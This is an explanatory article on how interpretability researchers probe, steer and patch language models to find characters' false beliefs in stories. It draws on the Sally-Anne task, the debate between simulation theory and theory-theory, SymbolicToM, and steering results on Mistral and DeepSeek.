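# How language models track the beliefs of characters who never speak

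## False-belief stories and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Given a story, it can often answer questions about what the people in the story believe, including people who are wrong about the facts and people who never say a word. Researchers have begun to search for such beliefs inside the network: they try to read a character's belief out of the numbers that the model computes, to change it, and to trace how the model arrives at it. Their methods come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Their test stories come from developmental psychology. A typical one runs like this:

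> Anna fills a flask with tea and goes out to the stable. While she is gone, her brother Tom empties the flask and fills it with coffee. Anna comes back and picks up the flask.

A human reader can easily tell that Anna thinks the flask holds tea. To give the same answer, a language model has to either follow the story or use a shortcut that happens to produce the same word. Following the story means retaining both drinks, registering that Anna was out when Tom made the change, inferring that she didn't see it, and treating the question as one about her belief, since the flask now holds coffee.

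### The false-belief task

Psychologists devised these stories to find out when children grasp that other people can be wrong. The work grew out of Premack and Woodruff's (1978) question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to recognize that other minds may differ from one's own. Bennett suggested in a reply, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978), changing part of a situation in front of the animal while the other agent was not looking, for instance by turning a key, and then seeing what the animal expected that agent to do.

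In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) credit Dennett (*Beliefs about Beliefs*, 1978) and others with explaining why such a change matters. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches a hungry person start to search. The observer can predict that the person will look in the basket just from knowing the chocolate is there, without considering the person's mind. But if the person falsely believes the chocolate is somewhere else, its actual location gives the wrong prediction, and the observer has to use the person's belief instead.

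If Anna had stayed in the kitchen and watched Tom, the right answer would be "coffee", and a model could get it right by ignoring her and reporting what is in the flask. In the story as told, the flask holds coffee but Anna believes it holds tea, so that shortcut gives the wrong answer. However, a model that always named the first drink in a story would still correctly answer "tea". A careful test therefore pairs the two versions, so that neither always naming the first drink nor always naming the current one gets both right.

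Wimmer and Perner turned the idea into an experiment in 1983. Children between three and nine watched two sketches in which a protagonist put an object in one place and someone moved it while he was away. The children then pointed to where he would look when he returned. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had lost track of the original place in only about 20% of cases.

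In the next part of the sketches, the protagonist wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly expected him to search at x also judged correctly, 85% of the time, that he would send the rival to y and the friend to x. This is hard because the lie sends the rival to the place where the object really is, so a child who tracks only the object gets both answers backwards. The correct answers depend on both what the protagonist believes and what he wants.

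Psychologists working on autism simplified the design in 1985 into the Sally-Anne task, which became the standard version. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Four-year-olds tend to succeed and younger children tend to fail. Bloom and German regard success as informative but warn against reading much into failure. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows.

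Even when a language model passes a false-belief task, the result is hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, see hardly any doubt that the training data of GPT-3, an early large model, included such tasks, and they have become more widely discussed since. A model could pass by interpolating between stories in its training data instead of tracking what the character believes. Its answer alone doesn't show which it did, so researchers look at what happens inside the model between the story and the answer.

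### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

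Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each token the residual stream. Layers do not replace the stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after a layer is

x′ = x + a + m

where x is the stream as it enters the layer, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Because the vector is so long, it can hold many things side by side in different subspaces. A subspace is a small set of directions within the vector, and a researcher can change the values along those directions while leaving the rest alone.

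Information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. A head at a later token gives each earlier token a weight, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. In Anna's story, a head at the end of the question might give most of its weight to "flask" and copy information about a drink from that token.

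A token's stream can draw on the text up to that point but never on what comes later, which limits where a false belief could be. The stream at Anna's first mention cannot hold hers, because at that point she is not yet wrong and the model has not read about Tom. Only the last token's stream can draw on the whole text, and the model predicts the next word from it, so it is an obvious place to take a reading.

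### Probes, steering and interchange interventions

Suppose a team suspects that the model, by the end of Anna's story, has registered that her belief is false. The weakest of the three available tests is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) as its input. The team writes several hundred stories on Anna's pattern with other people and other objects. In half of them the character misses the change, and in the other half the character sees it. They run every story through the model, save the residual stream at the last token in some chosen layer, and label each saved vector 1 for a false belief and 0 for a true one. A linear probe is then a logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes in essence as

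P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the saved vector, w is a list of weights that training adjusts, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe sorts new stories well above chance, the stream contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of story, and a weighted sum is enough to read it out.

A successful probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model, and the model may never use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it. Also, if every false-belief story contains a phrase like "while she is gone", a detector for that phrase will score as well as a detector for false belief, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

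Keller and Eisenmann describe a study that shows the gap between decoding and use. A linear classifier, reading activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In later layers, that information either disappears or takes a form that a linear classifier can no longer separate. They conclude that a wrong answer from a model does not always mean that the network failed to register the right one. A probe on Anna's story could likewise output "false belief" while the model answered "coffee".

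Steering goes a step further, because it changes the activations and watches the output. The team picks a direction in the residual stream, for instance the probe's own weights w, and adds a multiple of it while the model processes the question:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push. If a push towards "false belief" turns a mistaken "coffee" into "tea", and a push the other way turns "tea" into "coffee", the direction has a causal effect on the answer. These changes count as evidence of causation on the interventionist account that Millière and Buckner set out, in which one thing causes another if some change to the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

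The evidence still doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes. Strong steering can push the stream to values that ordinary text would not produce, and the answer may then change for reasons unrelated to Anna, such as a general bias towards whichever drink was mentioned first. Two controls help test for this. Adding a random direction of the same length should not change the answer, and steering should not change the answer to "What is in the flask?", which remains coffee whatever Anna believes.

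In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two stories and replace an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other. Because the model produced the replacement itself, this avoids unnatural values at the point of the change. Interpretability papers often call this patching. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for example, uses the term for inserting the outputs of attention heads on one text into the model's run on a minimally different text.

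With the right second story, this tests what the activation does. For example, Anna might fill the flask with milk, stay in the kitchen, and watch Tom replace the milk with juice. She now correctly believes that the flask holds juice. The team copies the stream at one token and one layer from the run on this story into the original tea-and-coffee run, lets the remaining layers finish, and reads the answer.

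| Answer in the original story after the exchange | What the copied activation appears to carry |
|---|---|
| Tea | Nothing that the answer depends on at this point |
| Juice | The answer itself, as a particular drink |
| Coffee | Something like "Anna saw the change", which later layers apply to the drinks in the original story |

"Coffee" is the striking outcome because the second story contains no coffee, so the activation copied from it cannot have carried the word. It must have carried something that led the rest of the network to select the other drink. That could be "Anna saw the change", but it might also be "pick the later drink". Deciding between them requires another pair of stories in which the two descriptions predict different answers. An unchanged "tea" also proves little, since the same information may be present at other tokens that the team left untouched. Swapping a single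 subspace instead of the whole vector narrows the test further.

### Characters who never speak

Anna is a non-speaking character, meaning that the text describes her but gives her no words. If the story continued with her speaking to offer a visitor a drink, her line would depend on what she believes is in the flask, and a model that predicts text well would have to predict that line. A belief of Anna's found in the activations at that moment might then be there only because the network is preparing her next words.

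Anna never speaks, so if the model still represents her belief, it does so for some reason other than predicting her dialogue. It may need the belief to answer a question about her or to predict the narration, since a story in which Anna pours from the flask is likely to mention her surprise.

It also leaves the narration as the only source for what she thinks. A narrator can state the belief, as in "Anna believes that the flask holds tea," and a model can then answer a question about it by finding and repeating that sentence. The original story has no such sentence, so the model has to infer the belief from what Anna did and what she could see. In another version of the story, Tom fills an empty flask with coffee while Anna is at the stable, and she returns to find it closed on the table. She has no belief about its contents, true or false, so the right answer is that she does not know.

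Studies can easily confuse a stated belief with an inferred one, because a single story may contain both. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) presents BigToM, a benchmark of short stories that come in versions with and without a sentence stating the character's initial belief. Gandhi and colleagues expected that sentence to make the task easier, since the model no longer has to infer the initial belief from what the character saw. But the sentence comes before the situation in the story changes, so the model still has to infer whether the character's belief persists from whether she noticed the change.

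Ignorance and false belief are harder to keep apart, because in both the character missed something. A probe that learns to separate characters who saw an event from those who did not will group the Anna who expects tea with the Anna who has no idea. Bloom and German describe an experiment by O'Neill (1996) in which two-year-olds watched a toy being put on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. They were adjusting to what a parent had missed at about half the age when children usually pass the Sally-Anne task. Evidence that a network tracks what Anna missed is likewise weaker than evidence that it represents her as expecting tea.

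A network that represents Anna as expecting tea could do so in more than one way. It might use simulation, running something like Anna's own perspective on the kitchen and deriving her further beliefs and actions from it. Or it might use bookkeeping, storing labelled propositions, such as "the flask holds tea" under Anna and "the flask holds coffee" under the facts, and looking up the one that answers the question.

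## Simulating a character or keeping a record

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about much the same choice in people. Nearly all of them agree that a person who hears Anna's story can work out that she expects tea, but they disagree about how. The two main accounts of this ability, often called mindreading or theory of mind, are the theory-theory and the simulation theory.

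### How people work out what others believe

According to the theory-theory, people have general principles about minds, mostly without being able to state them, and apply them to particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a law about decisions: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, they will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. Anna wants tea and believes that pouring from the flask will get her some, so she will pour. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children learn such principles the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them in light of new evidence. Other theory-theorists think that much of the theory is innate.

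Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the alternative, simulation theory, in separate papers in 1986. It holds that people don't need a store of principles about minds, because they can use their own minds as models. A reader imagines believing that the flask holds tea and wanting some. Her own decision-making works from those imagined states to an imagined decision to pour. The process runs "off-line", so she doesn't reach for a flask, and she attributes the decision to Anna.

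Simulation theorists disagree about that last step. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Alvin Goldman argues that the reader notices the imagined state in herself, classifies it as a belief or a decision, and then attributes it to Anna. Gordon thinks the reader doesn't need to look inward. Once she has taken up Anna's position, she can tell whether Anna believes the flask holds tea by asking whether it does in the world as Anna sees it.

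Imagined beliefs can lead to further ones. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, can infer within the imagined scenario that people in Rome speak French. She combines an imagined premise with a belief of her own, and needs no separate information about what a person who thinks Rome is in France would believe about its language.

Simulating someone else's mental state takes more than producing a state that resembles it. Susan Hurley pointed out that a person might arrive at a copy of someone else's visual state by reasoning from detailed knowledge of vision, which is the kind of process that the theory-theory describes. She therefore defined simulation as reuse, in which the mechanism that produces one's own mental states runs again for a different purpose. Goldman objected that reuse alone is too loose a criterion, since a person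 who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses her visual system without simulating a friend who is looking at a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

Many theorists now expect that people use both simulation and theory. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) proposed a hybrid in which people rely mainly on a tacit theory and supplement it with simulation. Heal's hybrid gives simulation the larger part. She thinks people use it to follow rational steps from one belief or desire to another, and use theory for the rest. If Anna had taken a drug, for example, a reader couldn't predict its effects by imagining her beliefs and would need to know something about the drug.

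### What it means for a language model to simulate

A person who simulates someone else can reuse her own beliefs and decision-making system. It is an open question whether a language model has either, and people who call language models simulators have usually used the word in a different sense.

This use of "simulation", which refers to generating text, spread through online discussion of GPT-3 in 2022. The text so far is the state of a small world, the model supplies the rule by which that state changes, and the people who appear in the text, whether or not they speak, are "simulacra". This describes how the text develops but leaves open how the network computes the rule. It doesn't imply that the network contains a small simulation of Anna that it runs forward in time, although readers have sometimes taken it that way.

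Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds use the same vocabulary in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). Their simulator is a base model plus the loop that picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. They focus mainly on the dialogue agent, the chatbot that a user talks to. They think it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the dialogue agent itself, though a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs if it convincingly plays a character who does. This account describes whoever is speaking. Anna has no lines, so the model can only play the narrator in her story.

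Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models, in predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text "and other agents mentioned within it", which includes characters who never speak. He also claims that these representations causally affect what the model predicts. In one pair of his samples from a GPT-3 model, a silent character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the bowling ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect.

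Andreas's experiment, however, is about authors. He invented an encyclopedia in which some authors believe a set of propositions A, others believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author's type. He trained a small LSTM, an older kind of network, on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token of an article recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for type-A articles, the network produced type-A propositions 89% of the time.

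The network had clearly inferred something about the author and used it. But a label "type A" attached to a list of propositions would explain the result as well as a simulated author would. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the encyclopedia's propositions are unconnected, so its authors never infer one belief from another.

Andreas also discusses his 2021 work with Li and Nye on stories and laboratory instructions. They edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is closer to the evidence required for the simulation reading, because changing one represented fact changed an action. But the agent's beliefs about the beaker matched the text's description, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model kept the two separate, as it must to track Anna's beliefs.

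### A tracker that keeps only records

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, a program that keeps records as graphs outside the language model, where anyone can inspect them. The nodes are characters, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "is in". The program keeps one graph for the true state of the world, one for each character's beliefs, and others for what each character thinks another believes.

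In their example, Alice puts celery in a basket while Bob is in the room with her. She goes out, and Bob moves the celery to a box. The graphs would hold these entries for the celery:

| Graph | After Alice puts the celery down | After Bob moves it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | in the basket | in the box |
| Alice | in the basket | in the basket |
| Bob | in the basket | in the box |
| Alice's view of Bob | in the basket | in the basket |
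| Bob's view of Alice | in the basket | in the basket |

The program reads the story one sentence at a time. At "Bob then moves the celery into the box", it looks for edges in the world graph that the sentence contradicts and finds "the celery is in the basket". It prompts a language model to state the result of the action, turns the answer into a new edge, and adds that edge to the world graph. It then identifies the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new edge in the graph, directly or through other nodes. Bob is the only witness because he is in the room and Alice isn't. The program then deletes the outdated edge and makes the same update in the graphs that involve only witnesses. This changes Bob's graph, but not Alice's graph or the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes, since she wasn't there to see the move. When a character enters a room, the program adds everything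 the world graph contains about that room to the character's graph.

To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program picks the graph for Bob's view of Alice and collects the story sentences that produced it. It gives only those sentences to a language model, with the simpler question "Where is the celery?" The model doesn't have to keep Alice's view separate from the truth, because the program has already removed the sentences she doesn't know about.

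On ToMi, a benchmark of stories that follow the Sally-Anne pattern, SymbolicToM raised the accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci by 38 percentage points to 92%, averaged over question types. A system can therefore answer most false-belief questions of this kind with labelled entries and a rule about who was present, so correct answers are no evidence that a model simulates the characters.

The records contain only what the story or the rules put there, but human readers also draw on what they know about the world. Sclar and colleagues tested people on versions of a ToMi story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. The benchmark's answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of human answers agreed. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because readers knew that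 pantries tend to be in kitchens, a fact the story never mentions, and inferred that Ethan would have seen the apple arrive.

### Four tests for telling the readings apart

On the simulation reading, a model that processes Anna's part of the story enters a state in which "the flask holds tea" functions as a fact. The parts of the network that normally draw conclusions from the story's facts then use it to draw conclusions for Anna. On the bookkeeping reading, the model stores a link between Anna, the flask and tea, and retrieves "tea" when a question calls for it. Her other beliefs and her actions stay the same unless another process updates them.

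A belief is *persistent* if the model represents it before anyone asks about it. Researchers could test for this by looking for "tea" in the activations at the words "picks up the flask", long before any question. If the belief appears only once the question arrives, the model may be reconstructing it from the story on demand. Neither result is strong evidence by itself of whether the model is simulating the character or keeping a record, because SymbolicToM keeps Alice's entry permanently without simulating anything, and people can start simulating someone when they need a prediction. Persistence matters more for a model that is supposed to follow Anna through the story as it reads.

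*Inference* concerns whether new conclusions follow from the belief within the character's frame, the context that holds what the character takes to be true. If Anna's story also mentions that she knows her neighbour Erik can't drink coffee, she would think that he could have some of what is in the flask, although in fact he couldn't. The story states neither conclusion, so a lookup of what Anna thinks about Erik and the flask would find no entry. A companion story in which Erik can't drink tea reverses both answers, which guards against a model that simply favours "yes".

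To test for *integration*, a team changes the belief inside the network and checks what else changes. Suppose they replace "tea" with "soup" in the activations that seem to hold Anna's belief about what is in the flask. If the model connects this belief to the rest of her mental life, it should now predict that she reaches for a bowl and thinks there is something to eat. It should still represent the flask as containing coffee. If the edit changes only the answer to "What does Anna think is in the flask?", the team has found something the model uses to answer that question, but the result doesn't support the claim that the model simulates her perspective.

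A mechanism has *mind-specificity* if it differs from the one the model uses for non-mental contexts. An old photograph of Anna's kitchen can be out of date, just as her belief can, and the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces classes beliefs, pictures and hypotheticals as contexts of one general kind. If a model handled the photograph and Anna's belief identically, describing that mechanism as taking her perspective would be odd, since a photograph has no perspective. But a shared mechanism wouldn't rule out simulation. Goldman argues that we use one faculty of imagination to simulate other people and to imagine the future and other places. A separate mechanism wouldn't establish simulation either, because a model might simply keep a separate record for minds.

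Inference and integration therefore provide most of the evidence for telling simulation from record-keeping. A model that only keeps a record of a character's beliefs should fail at both, at least when it couldn't have copied the conclusion or action from a familiar story.

### Shared representations and errors towards the truth

If a model represented "the flask holds tea" in the same way whether tea is really in the flask or Anna only thinks it is, that would not show whether the model simulates Anna or keeps a record of her beliefs. Simulation would explain the shared format because the model would be reusing its machinery for facts to handle beliefs. But a record-keeper would also have good reason to use one format for both, because it makes storage simpler. SymbolicToM, for example, stores the true world and the characters' beliefs in graphs with the same structure, and tells the graphs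 apart by whose they are.

The other kind of evidence comes from mistakes. People tend to attribute their own knowledge to others who lack it, and simulation theorists cite this as evidence for their view. Readers who simulate Anna have to set aside what they know about the coffee, which takes effort, and when they fail, they will expect Anna to know about it too. A language model that answers "coffee" when asked what Anna thinks might be failing in the same way, or it might have retrieved the wrong record. SymbolicToM would make the same error if it wrongly recorded Alice as a witness to the move, or used the world graph instead of hers.

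The number of answers an error affects might be more informative than the error's direction. If the truth has leaked into a simulated perspective, the model should treat Anna as knowing about the coffee throughout, so that she keeps the flask away from Erik and isn't surprised when she drinks. A faulty lookup could make one answer wrong and leave the others correct. This test isn't decisive, though, because an entry that was wrong from the start, such as one written for a character wrongly counted as a witness, would affect every answer that relied on it.

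### Simulations built out of records

A defender of the simulation reading can reply that simulating a character and keeping a record are compatible, because any simulation has to store its state somewhere. A flight simulator stores an aeroplane's altitude and speed as numbers in memory, and it is still simulating a flight. On this view, labelled entries in a network could be how the model implements a simulation, so finding them doesn't settle whether there is one.

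SymbolicToM gives the reply some support. In its last step, it gives a language model a description of the world as Alice knows it and asks where the celery is, which is close to Gordon's account of how a simulator answers questions about belief. The records outside the model only keep track of beliefs, but the system as a whole treats Alice's graph as if it were the world and has a general reasoner answer from it.

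In the philosophical dispute over simulation, Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulating another person's mind amounts to applying a theory of it. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagines the bridge doing depends on what he knows about physics, and pretending to have someone else's beliefs should work the same way. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other far more than they resemble bridges, so one person can run the same process as another without needing a theory of it. This answer doesn't straightforwardly apply to language models, because a network need not resemble the character whose beliefs it tracks, and whatever it has learned about people came from text about them.

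The reply about records is fair, but if every stored entry can count as part of a simulation, no experiment could provide evidence against the simulation reading. To keep that reading testable, its proponents have to specify a process that operates on the entries and name some consequences that no entry already contains. They should also identify which parts of the network carry out the process. If simulation involves reuse, these are the same parts the network uses to draw conclusions from the facts of the story, and researchers can check this by disabling them.

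Research on people suggests a way to do such a check. Goldman and Sripada (2005) collected cases in which people who could no longer feel an emotion also could no longer recognize it in other people's faces. People with Huntington's disease, for example, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in a face, although they still know about disgust. In a language model, researchers could disable the components that use the flask's real contents to conclude that Erik can't drink from it. If the model reuses those components for Anna, it should also no longer conclude that she would think it fine for him to drink from the flask, but it should still answer "tea" when asked what she believes is in it.

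A defender of bookkeeping could accept that result and say that a general reasoner had retrieved one of Anna's recorded beliefs and reasoned from it. The two sides then differ only on whether the reasoner uses Anna's beliefs as a set, with the facts kept out, or retrieves them one at a time. A conclusion that depends on two of her false beliefs at once would test this better. Suppose Anna is wrong about what drink is in the flask and about which drink Erik avoids. To predict whether she offers him the flask, the model has to reason from both false beliefs without substituting the truth for either. People in the debate about humans have mostly settled for hybrids of the two views, and a language model might also keep a record for simple questions and do something more like simulation for questions such as this one.

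### When a representation counts as a belief

All four tests assume that a team can tell when it has found a belief in the activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria are meant for the model's own beliefs, so the question is whether the model internally marks claims as true or false and whether those marks help determine its output.

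*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs are nearly consistent, that the method works on compound sentences, and that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change the decoded belief. *Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. *Use* means that the model uses the representation in a way appropriate to belief. One way to test this is to alter the activations that seem to encode truth and see whether the model gets worse at judging whether sentences like "Paris is in France" are true.

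No single criterion is enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too permissive, because many properties besides truth are coherent. One is being believed by most Westerners, which will also coincide with truth on most data sets that researchers can build.

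Accuracy is the criterion that changes most when applied to Anna. Her belief about the flask is false, so a representation that captures it correctly would fail a test of truth. It has to be judged against what the story gives her reason to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein considered reasonableness as a criterion for the model's own beliefs and rejected it, partly because it is hard to know what falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. That difficulty mostly disappears in a short story, where Anna's evidence is a few sentences that the experimenter wrote. The representation could still track a rival property, which here might be "the drink that the story mentions first" or "the drink in the same sentence as Anna's name".

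Coherence has to hold within each frame but not between frames. If the model attributes to Anna the belief that the flask holds tea, it should also attribute to her the belief that the flask does not hold coffee, while representing both as false in reality. This requirement can't be too strict, since real people miss consequences of what they believe. Uniformity has to hold across characters and topics, so a probe trained on Anna and her flask should also work for Ethan and his hat. To meet the use requirement, changing the representation of Anna's belief should change what the model predicts she will do, as in the test of integration, without changing the model's own answer about the flask.

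The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein could set this requirement aside for a model's own beliefs, because any representation of truth can assign the wrong truth value. The requirement matters again for beliefs the model attributes to a character, because the character can be wrong about the world and the model can be wrong about the character. Anna is wrong about what is in the flask, which holds coffee. A model that attributes "coffee" to her misrepresents her belief, but a probe that scores answers only by whether they match the real contents would count that model as correct.

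## Decoding and steering the belief of a barista

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, searched for characters' beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with seven billion parameters. They then tried to change its answers about those characters by steering it. Their stories come from BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. While she is busy with another task, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor, who never speaks, sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

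BigToM contains 200 such stories. GPT-4 wrote them from a template with slots for a character, a desire, something the character perceives or does, an event that changes the situation, and whether the character notices the event. Zhu and colleagues used the versions meant to leave out the character's initial belief, but a few still include it, such as one about a chef who buys tomatoes "which he believes are ripe and perfect".

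### Four combinations of story and statement

To collect activations, Zhu and colleagues gave the model a story followed by a statement about the pitcher, but no question. They gave each pair of story and statement two labels. The *protagonist* label is true if Noor believes the statement. The *oracle* label is true if the statement fits the facts of the story.

| Ending | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
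|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher holds almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher holds oat milk | False | False |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher holds almond milk | False | True |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher holds oat milk | True | False |

The oracle and protagonist labels match in the two rows where Noor sees the swap and differ in the two where she misses it, so the oracle label doesn't predict the protagonist label across the four rows. A probe that detected only what is true would get Noor's beliefs right half the time.

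Each probe is a logistic regression on the output of one attention head at the last token of the statement. The team trained one probe per label for every head in every layer. Oracle probes were accurate for many heads outside the first few layers, and the most accurate were in the middle layers. Protagonist probes did no better than guessing for most heads, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on the validation data.

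With so many heads, some will do well on a single split of the data by luck. To address this, Zhu and colleagues retrained the probes on 100 random splits and reported the results in the appendix. The best oracle head averaged 97.8% accuracy and the best protagonist head 78.3%, and the ten best protagonist heads were all in the same layer. They also trained a four-way probe to identify which row of the table a text belonged to. Its best head averaged 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

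*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes these results to mean that the model keeps the two perspectives separate. Linear probes can recover both the facts and Noor's beliefs, but they recover the facts far more reliably. They also can't show whether Mistral uses either one to answer a question.

### Steering Mistral and DeepSeek

To find out, Zhu and colleagues used a method called inference-time intervention. While the model writes its answer, they change the output h of selected heads to

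h′ = h + ασθ

where θ is a direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and α sets the strength of the push. In Mistral, they did this to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

They compared four directions, including a random one as a control. The protagonist direction pushes towards "Noor believes this statement", and the reversed oracle direction pushes away from "this statement is true". The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and pushes towards "Noor believes this statement, but it is false", the last row of the table above.

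Mistral and another small model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, then answered two-option questions about what each character believes. The table gives the share of stories in which each model answered correctly when the character saw the change, when the character missed it, and in both versions of the same story.

| Steering | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
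|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Reversed oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering along the joint direction doubles Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubles the share of stories it gets right in both versions. The protagonist direction does not help Mistral, and the team suggests that the signal for the facts may overpower it. In DeepSeek, the joint direction raises false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of stories with both versions right only rises from 0.37 to 0.38, and a random direction does slightly better.

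### Better belief reasoning or a push away from the facts

These accuracies determine what share of the stories falls under each possible outcome. Leaving aside answers in an unusable format, if a model is right only when the character saw the change, its answer is the current state in both versions. If it is right only when the character missed the change, its answer is the earlier state in both.

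| Out of 100 stories | Both versions right | Right only if the character saw | Right only if the character missed it | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 31 | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, joint direction | 58 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 37 | 36 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 38 | 25 | 36 | 1 |

Steering more than tripled the number of stories in which DeepSeek named the earlier state whether or not the character had seen the change. The model didn't get better at telling the two versions apart, so its higher false-belief score mostly reflects a general shift away from naming the current state.

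Steering did help Mistral tell the two versions of a story apart. Before steering, it named the current state in both versions of 64 stories, and steering cut that number to 27, mainly by making both answers right. Even so, Mistral may not have reasoned any better about beliefs. It could already have leaned slightly more towards "oat milk" when Noor missed the swap, but not enough to outweigh its tendency to name the current state. Weakening that tendency equally in every story would then change only the answer in the version where she missed the swap. Consistent with this, the reversed oracle direction, which comes from a probe for the facts, raised the share of stories with both versions right from 0.31 to 0.41.

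Some of Mistral's written answers support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues list 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected, which account for the whole rise from 0.33 to 0.66. In at least three of them, Mistral had described the belief correctly before steering but picked the wrong letter. In one story, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes without his noticing. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed" but then wrote that the chef believes they are ripe and perfect. In these cases Mistral had already identified the character's belief, and steering only made the letter match it.

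In another story, a teacher doesn't notice that a power cut has turned off his projector. The steered model answered that he believes it is ready to use, and added "(before the power outage)". Steering towards either his perspective or the earlier state of the story could produce that answer.

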